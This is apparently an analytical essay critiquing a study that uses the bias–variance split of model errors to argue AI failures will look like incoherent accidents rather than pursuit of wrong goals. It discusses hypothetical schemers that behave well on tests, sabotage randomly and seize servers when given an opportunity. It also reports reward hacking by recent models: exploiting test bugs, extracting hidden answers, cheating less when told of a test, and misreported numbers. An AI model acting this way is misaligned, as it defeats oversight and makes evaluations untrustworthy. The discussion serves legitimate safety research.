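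David Johnston gave the best defense of the premise. He argued that a system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective usually knows the best action and has no reason to choose another. It will randomize only when doing so is at least as good, so its failures should generally be consistent. He also considered a system that picks an objective at random and then pursues it competently, like the agent that favors a different supplier in each run. He thought such a system would be unstable because it would have to remember a lot about its objective. If it forgot what it was doing yesterday, it might pick another objective today and end up flailing.

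For language models, this instability is less certain than Johnston suggests. A model rereads its own text as it works, so an objective it writes down early stays available for the rest of the run. When a model wrote out its task before answering the car wash question, that sentence matched the outcome every time. But a short answer is much easier to keep consistent with an objective than a week of work. In Anthropic's reruns of a cybersecurity exercise, a reminder had lost much of its effect after three turns. How long a randomly chosen aim lasts in an agent has to be tested, and a variance share computed from final outcomes doesn't measure it.

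### Consistent failures without a goal

The converse inference, from consistent failure to a wrong goal, is even weaker. Suppose a model learned from an outdated manual that the highest safe dose of a drug is 4 grams a day, when the current limit is 3. It gives the old figure every time, so its variance share is 0. The error comes from the outdated manual rather than from a goal of giving patients too much, and the model would probably give the right figure if the prompt included the new manual.

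Hägele and colleagues nevertheless describe failures dominated by bias as "systematic misalignment" and equate them with consistently pursuing a wrong objective. RobertM challenged this equation with the examples of a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the broken model example but replied that the measure is undefined for the rock until someone specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with ideal ones. Both are easy to specify, though. If a test counts silence as a wrong answer, a rock fails every question in the same way, so variance's share of its error is 0, just as it is for the broken model.

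Johnston thought these examples were weak because the study is about what happens at high capability, and rocks aren't capable. This is a fair defense of the trend the team wanted to measure, but capable models can have misconceptions too, and these are part of their bias. A falling variance share could therefore mean that a wrong goal is emerging, or only that the remaining mistakes are ones that training never corrected.

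Behavior can seem purposeful without a goal behind it. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that simple reactions to a stimulus look like coherent pursuit of a goal only in a narrow set of contexts, giving the examples of a thermostat and a robot that tries to minimize the amount of blue it sees. A robot that shoots at everything blue seems to have the goal of removing blue objects, until someone projects a blue light on a wall and the robot keeps firing at the wall. Running it again in the original room would never reveal that it lacks this goal, because repeating one task shows only whether the same situation produces the same result.

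### What the failures on benchmarks can reveal

The premise that models' failures vary on hard tasks has better support, at least for models from the summer of 2025. The variance share rose with reasoning length or number of actions in every kind of test. However, most of these tests were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. A model with a hidden goal of gaining power would have no reason to prefer option C to option B on a chemistry question, and it might well try to answer correctly to make a good impression. If it failed, it would probably be because the question was hard, so variation in its mistakes would reveal nothing about its goal.

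Models with and without a wrong goal should therefore show nearly the same variance on GPQA or MMLU, so high variance on these benchmarks hardly changes the odds that a model has a wrong goal.

The coding tasks and the questionnaires about survival are more relevant, since a system could gain something by sabotaging a program or giving a particular answer. But a wrong goal might matter in only a few situations, which a pooled variance share can obscure. Suppose an agent passes each of 990 tasks half the time and deliberately sabotages another 10 in every run. The variance share for all 1,000 tasks is 0.49, compared with 0.50 without the sabotage. Most of the error can therefore be variance even when a small set of failures is completely consistent, and those failures may be the important ones. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also suggests that the scatter might reflect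 the questions more than the models.

Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion in one important way. They divide bias into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from its training objective. If $\bar{x}$ is the model's average behavior, $s$ is what the training objective rewards and $t$ is what the developers wanted, then

$$\bar{x}-t=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-s)}_{\text{model misses the objective}}+\underbrace{(s-t)}_{\text{objective is wrong}}$$

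The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a meaningfully wrong objective, so their results concern only goals that nobody trained for. They worry that a badly specified objective would come to cause most of the error in more capable models.

A model's failure to fully learn its training objective can partly cancel out an error in the objective itself. Suppose the developers want a value of 10, but the training objective rewards 12. A model that averages 11 has a bias of 1, because bias is the squared distance between the average and 10. A better-trained model that has learned the objective perfectly averages 12, which gives it a bias of 4.

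### Very small errors

RobertM's other example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He wrote that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, that goal would not be consistent across instances (copies of the model) or across time. He added that things could still go wrong, and that his claim did not cover goals that developers train into a model directly.

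Much of the comfort here comes from the size of the error rather than its split between bias and variance. For example, one model might have a 0.1% chance of failing each of 1,000 tasks on any run, while another always fails one of those tasks and never fails the rest. Both have an average error of 0.001, but variance makes up 99.9% of the first model's error and none of the second's. Running every task once is certain to expose the second model's fault, and the developers can then repair it or keep the model away from that task. The same test has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in the first model, but that failure wouldn't show where the next one will occur. The second model is worse if the task it fails is common or dangerous. The variance share doesn't measure how often a task comes up or how much damage a failure does, so it can't show which model is safer.

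Sohl-Dickstein's claim about consistency across copies is reasonable if the failures differ from one another. But as the stolen-money example showed, a share near 1 doesn't establish that they do. A million runs of RobertM's model would include about 1,000 failures, and all of them could serve the same aim.

The claim about consistency across time has less support. Sohl-Dickstein based it on the finding that variance makes up a larger share of error as reasoning gets longer. This shows that long runs differ more from one another than short ones do, but not that the aim changes during a run. The variance between runs would also grow if the agent picked a direction early in each run and kept to it. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether an agent's actions late in a run still serve the same aim as its earlier ones.

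### Systems that behave well during tests

A deceptive schemer is a system that hides a wrong goal and cooperates until it can act on the goal successfully. RobertM wrote that the study "basically assumes away" this possibility, and told Johnston that such systems look "incoherent" but friendly while people are measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein rejected the criticism, saying that a deceptive schemer is a clear case of failure dominated by bias, because it consistently achieves a specific outcome that people don't want.

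They disagree partly because they have different measurements in mind. Suppose a schemer does its best on ordinary tasks and fails 5% of the time through honest mistakes, but always takes control of the company's servers when it gets a real opportunity.

| Situations measured | Target | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | The right result | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
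| Real opportunities | No takeover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 ordinary tasks and one opportunity | As above | 0.0595 | 0.0125 | 0.0470 | 0.79 |

Sohl-Dickstein's statement correctly describes the second row, where the error includes what the system does once it has its opportunity. RobertM's statement correctly describes the first row, which is all that a benchmark can contain if the system recognizes tests. Only the first row can be measured before the harm occurs. As the bottom row shows, even a measurement that included the takeover would yield a high variance share if it pooled the takeover with enough ordinary work.

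Johnston argued that high variance should count against scheming, because there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers and no comparable reasons to expect it from systems that make mistakes. This is right for any situation in which a schemer would act on its scheme. It doesn't help with situations in which a schemer would cooperate, because its only failures there would be honest mistakes of the kind other systems make. On a questionnaire about being switched off, for example, a careful schemer would choose the aligned answer every time, so there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

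The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can create situations that a system takes for real opportunities. Some recent simulations try to do this, but models often suspect a test. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than half of its runs. A schemer that expected people to look for repeated failures could also sabotage their work at random intervals to make its failures look accidental.

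### Scoring runs against a candidate goal

Repeated runs can still establish something about goals, provided that researchers use the variance itself and not its share of the error. Let $g$ be the result that a suspected goal calls for, and $V$ the variance. The same split that works for the intended target works for $g$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (x_k-g)^2=(\bar{x}-g)^2+V\;\ge\;V$$

No choice of $g$ can bring the error below $V$, so a system with a large $V$ doesn't reliably produce any single fixed result on the scale the researchers measured. To that extent, the inference from high variance to the absence of a goal is sound.

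Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 between two departments, and its developers want an equal split. Over many runs, it gives the first department 70 on average, with a variance of 4. Its mean squared error is 404 against the intended 50 but only 4 against a candidate goal of 70, so it reliably does something other than what the developers wanted. If the variance were 400, the mean squared error would be at least 400 against any fixed allocation.

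Even then, the agent might be following a rule other than a fixed allocation. It might favor whichever department's manager flatters it more, and if a second model plays the managers, that manager might change from run to run. Researchers who suspect this should score each run by whether the money went to the manager who flattered the agent more. The agent with the backdoor similarly looks perfectly consistent when they score the result, even though it looks erratic when they score the file.

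Freedom to choose the score creates a new problem, because any behavior fits some goal. Grace discusses Rohin Shah's argument that even a creature that just twitches on the ground can be described as maximizing something, namely a quantity that is 1 if it makes exactly the twitches it does make and 0 otherwise. A researcher who looks through a set of failures for a common purpose will usually find one. Suppose a random failure has a 5% chance of serving any given goal, and the researcher considers 100 unrelated goals. The chance that at least one goal fits all the failures is about 22% for two failures and about 1% for three. It is therefore safer to find the candidate goal in one set of runs and test it on another.

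The new runs should also change the circumstances. Grace suggests that what makes something a preference may be a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, and repeating one task can't reveal such a tendency. Several changes would help to separate a goal from other causes:

| Change | Stable wrong goal | Misconception | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct fact | Failure continues | Failure stops | Little effect |
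| Block the usual way of reaching the result | System finds another way | System doesn't look for another way | Little effect |
| Make the failure work against the suspected goal | Failure stops | Failure continues | Little effect |

Lynch and colleagues made the last of these changes in their labeling experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 stopped giving wrong labels when they reversed the stated consequence. When a system finds another way around an obstacle, the variation in its actions is evidence for a goal, but a score based on those actions would count that variation as incoherence. A system that recognizes the tests could still hide its goal, so passing all of them would not rule out a schemer.

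The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* attributes part of the variance to forgotten information and proposes a reminder test that could help distinguish a forgotten instruction from a conflicting aim. It also suggests examining attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence its output. If an instruction has a strong influence early in a run but almost none when the model makes its decision, the model has probably lost track of it. If the instruction still has a strong influence but something else outweighs it, the model is more likely to have conflicting aims.

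Grace uses two parked cars to illustrate why a system's internals matter. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside. An attribution graph could in principle reveal such a difference in a model from a single failure.

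## What the findings imply for more capable systems

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior, and they consider steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for less likely. This forecast depends on two findings, that variance's share of error rises with task length and that making models larger doesn't reliably lower it, and on the assumption that people will give more capable models longer tasks. Sohl-Dickstein was less cautious in the 2023 essay, writing that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is not a likely result of creating artificial general intelligence.

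Variance will make up a larger share of error as models take on longer work if that share depends on a task's absolute length. If it depends instead on how hard the task is for a particular model, it may stay the same, because a week of work may be no harder for a better model than an hour was for its predecessor. The results on GPQA and SWE-bench can't distinguish between these possibilities, since the longer tasks were also the harder ones.

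An accident caused by an incoherent AI can still be a disaster. The first version of the blog post, quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, included a warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI. The revised version replaces this warning with a paragraph on the method's limits.

### When the training objective is wrong

The forecast covers only goals that nobody trained for, so it depends on how Hägele and colleagues divide bias by its source. If $m$ is the part that comes from the model, $s$ the part that comes from a wrong training objective and $V$ the variance, the squared error is

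$$\text{error}=(m+s)^2+V$$

They expect $m$ and $V$ to approach zero as models become more capable. But making a model more capable does not correct a faulty objective, so $s$ stays the same and eventually accounts for nearly all the error. The table shows four models of increasing capability, first with a correct objective and then with one that is off by 1 in the same direction as $m$.

| $m$ | $V$ | Error if $s=0$ | Variance share | Error if $s=1$ | Variance share |
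|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 0.08 |

After the same improvement, the best model's remaining failures look like accidents if its objective is correct, but are almost entirely consistent if the objective is faulty. The forecast that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents therefore depends on how well developers specify what they want, which the experiments did not examine.

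Benchmark scores alone can't show that $s$ is small. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing a set of unit tests, and it learns to write code that recognizes those tests and prints the expected results. If researchers then score it with the same tests, they measure zero error and therefore no bias. They would find the bias only by measuring error against a different target, such as a programmer's review of the code.

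### Extrapolating from measured trends

Sohl-Dickstein defended the forecast on LessWrong by pointing to scaling laws, where curves fitted to the prediction errors of small models often still hold for much larger ones. He expects measured relations between bias and variance to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments can. RobertM wrote in response to the original blog post that it extends trends from tiny models to superintelligence, and then draws conclusions from them about how such a system thinks.

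The complaint about tiny models applies mainly to the optimizer experiment, since the results on reasoning length come from models near the frontier in 2025. The other complaint is harder to answer, because a scaling law predicts one quantity that researchers measure in the same way at every size, while the forecast goes from errors on exam questions and coding tasks to a claim about what future systems will pursue. Sohl-Dickstein's forecast also involves several uncertain steps, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes his view from 2023 that predictions of that kind are almost impossible.

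Another trend gives some support to both sides. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months in the earlier chart. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, but this is the kind of persistence that Sohl-Dickstein has in mind.

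However, the trend transfers badly to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work. If success rates differ this much between benchmarks and ordinary work, the variance share probably does too, since it depends partly on the success rate.

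### Selection for steady work

Some commenters on LessWrong doubted that highly capable systems could be a hot mess, because AI companies compete to build agents that work steadily for longer. One of them granted that a system could become vastly capable without this steadiness if it learned to solve an enormous number of familiar problems. But the commenter argued that it would fail at new problems, which require long chains of steps that build on one another, and that companies want systems that can solve them. Sohl-Dickstein's reply to RobertM, that the companies work on total error and not on how it divides into bias and variance, also applies here.

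But training can change the composition of errors even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, a model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. It has no successes to learn from on a task it never passes, so it will keep failing there unless something it learns elsewhere happens to help. If a model passes 60 tasks half the time and never passes another 20, its variance share is 0.30. If training then raises the pass rate on the 60 tasks to 95% and leaves the rest unchanged, the share falls to 0.12. This kind of selection makes the remaining failures more consistent, contrary to the forecast.

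On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Taken at face value, these proportions limit the variance share of its pass/fail error to about 0.17, whatever its pass rates on the mixed tasks. If every hour of work had carried the same independent chance of failure, GPT-5 would have passed each of these tasks roughly 40% to 63% of the time, and the share would have been about 0.5. The true share is probably somewhat above 0.17, because METR runs each task only six times, and a model that fails all six might pass on a seventh attempt. Still, most of GPT-5's error on these tasks was bias, probably because it lacked the ability to do them rather than because it had a wrong goal.

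These figures cover one model and one range of task lengths, so they don't show whether the variance share rises with length. Researchers could test this better with METR's public raw data by computing the share for each model on tasks near its own 50% horizon. All the models would then have similar accuracy, so a share that rose from one generation to the next would support the forecast, while a flat share would suggest that only difficulty relative to a model's ability matters.

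Selection is also weaker where a program can't check success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal reports some progress at designing evaluations: METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But developers have no easy, reliable way to reward this kind of work, so the argument from selection is less useful for predicting how models will fail at it.

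### Capabilities and alignment

David Johnston offered a different reason to take the results seriously. According to one influential theory of misalignment, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, capabilities generalize further than alignment. Training gives a model a general skill at achieving things that carries over to new situations, but only loosely determines what the model tries to achieve. In a new situation, the model may therefore competently pursue the wrong thing.

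Johnston argued that a skilled system rarely has a reason to randomize, so a model that skillfully pursued a wrong goal would fail consistently. If the theory is wrong, a model in a new situation is more likely to make a mistake than to pursue a wrong goal skillfully, and its mistakes could be random or depend on unimportant details of the situation. A very capable model with high variance and low bias would therefore be evidence against the theory. Johnston was confident about the direction of this evidence but not its strength, and he later called the support for the forecast extremely weak.

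RobertM answered that both bias and variance will probably fall as models improve, but had no firm view on which would fall faster. RobertM thought either outcome would leave room for systems that deceive their developers. RobertM already considered a misaligned superintelligence that isn't deceptive unlikely, and asked whether the results should make it seem even less likely. Johnston replied that this was the wrong question, and argued that evidence that alignment keeps up with capabilities should make any misaligned superintelligence seem less likely. Johnston added that someone who doesn't change their estimate should explain why the evidence is irrelevant.

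Johnston is right about the logic, and there is a good reason to keep the change small. The theory is about situations that differ from training in ways that make the intended goal and other goals lead to different actions. Few of the exam questions and software bugs in the experiments are like that. Moving the coin in the platform game, so that going right no longer leads to it, is a much better test of the theory. Running each such test many times on frontier models would show whether they fail by consistently pursuing a different goal or by behaving inconsistently.

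### Composition and amount

Even a correct forecast of the variance share would not determine how much harm to expect. Suppose a service's older model always fails on 1% of requests and has a 4% chance of failing on each of the others. A newer model always fails on only 0.01% of requests and has a 0.1% chance of failing on each of the others. Because the newer model is better, people use it a thousand times as much.

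| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that always fail | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of failure on other requests | 4% | 0.1% |
| Variance share | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Requests per year | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Consistent failures per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Scattered failures per year | about 40,000 | about 1 million |

Variance's share of the error rises because consistent failures become 100 times rarer, while scattered failures become only 40 times rarer. Although both kinds are rarer per request, the number of requests grows enough that more of both occur each year.

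A small bias can also outweigh much larger random errors when many copies of a model do the same work. Suppose a purchasing agent pays 10 cents too much on average, and its prices vary around that average with a standard deviation of $10. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 100, so the variance share of the error is 0.9999. Over $n$ independent purchases, the consistent loss adds up to $0.10n$ dollars, while the random errors partly cancel and typically total about $10\sqrt{n}$ dollars. After 10,000 purchases, both amount to about $1,000. After 100 million, the consistent loss is $10 million and the random part is about $100,000.

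This cancellation doesn't apply to accidents, since a power plant that runs safely can't make up for one that melts down. Backups can help prevent accidents, provided that their failures are independent. If a plant has three controllers that each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a million. If the controllers are copies of one model that misreads the same rare situation, they could all fail together 1% of the time. That would make a joint failure up to 10,000 times as likely, even though each controller is just as reliable.

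How dangerous a system is depends at least as much on what it can do as on how it fails. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* imagined a young civilization of orcas, which would be much safer living next to nematode worms than next to humans. Yet a nematode may be more coherent than a human, in the sense that all its parts work toward the same few ends. A superintelligent system could be less coherent than people and still be more dangerous to them.

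### Reward hacking in 2026

The exception that Hägele and colleagues made for reward hacking has become more important since their experiments. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A successful cheat looks like a solved task until someone inspects it, so METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating.

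Newer models cheat less on some tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models in environments that offer a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 cheated mostly in two environments and hardly ever in the others. peralice then added one line to the prompt of an environment where Fable 5.2 had cheated, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

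| Model | Runs with the shortcut, original prompt | Variance share | Runs with the shortcut, added line | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 0.43 | 53% | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 0.66 | 7% | 0.93 |

Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a test, which suggests that the cheating is not accidental, since random slips would not depend so strongly on that line. Yet the variance shares, calculated by counting each shortcut as a failure, make the cheating look most like an accident when the line is present. The model may also have treated the line as a hint to follow the rules. peralice gathered the results in a couple of days and calls them tentative. They do not show that Fable 5.2 has stopped gaming its scores. It also exploited a flawed coding task from another benchmark, and some of its reports gave numbers that differed from those in its code.

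This is consistent with the forecast, which explicitly leaves out goals that training rewards, but it makes the forecast less reassuring because the failures it leaves out are common in recent models. Accidents and steady pursuit of a goal also overlap more than the forecast suggests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, models broke into real companies by mistake while steadily pursuing the goal of the exercise they had been given.

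Hägele and colleagues argue for more research on reward hacking and goal misspecification because, if models are less likely to develop goals that nobody trained for, every other danger makes up a larger share of the total risk. The same reasoning favors research on accidents, which they also call for in their ethics statement. RobertM objects that this change in priorities relies on the disputed claim about model size. However, the case for studying reward hacking no longer depends on that claim, because evaluators find reward hacking directly in current models.

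Accidents and reward hacking require different safety work. For accidents, one LessWrong commenter recommended STAMP and STPA, safety engineering methods that look for gaps in the control of a whole system rather than faults in single parts. Independent checks and repeated attempts should also help with accidents, but they would do much less against reward hacking. Copies of a model trained on a faulty reward are likely to favor the same shortcut, and a checker trained on that reward may approve the result.
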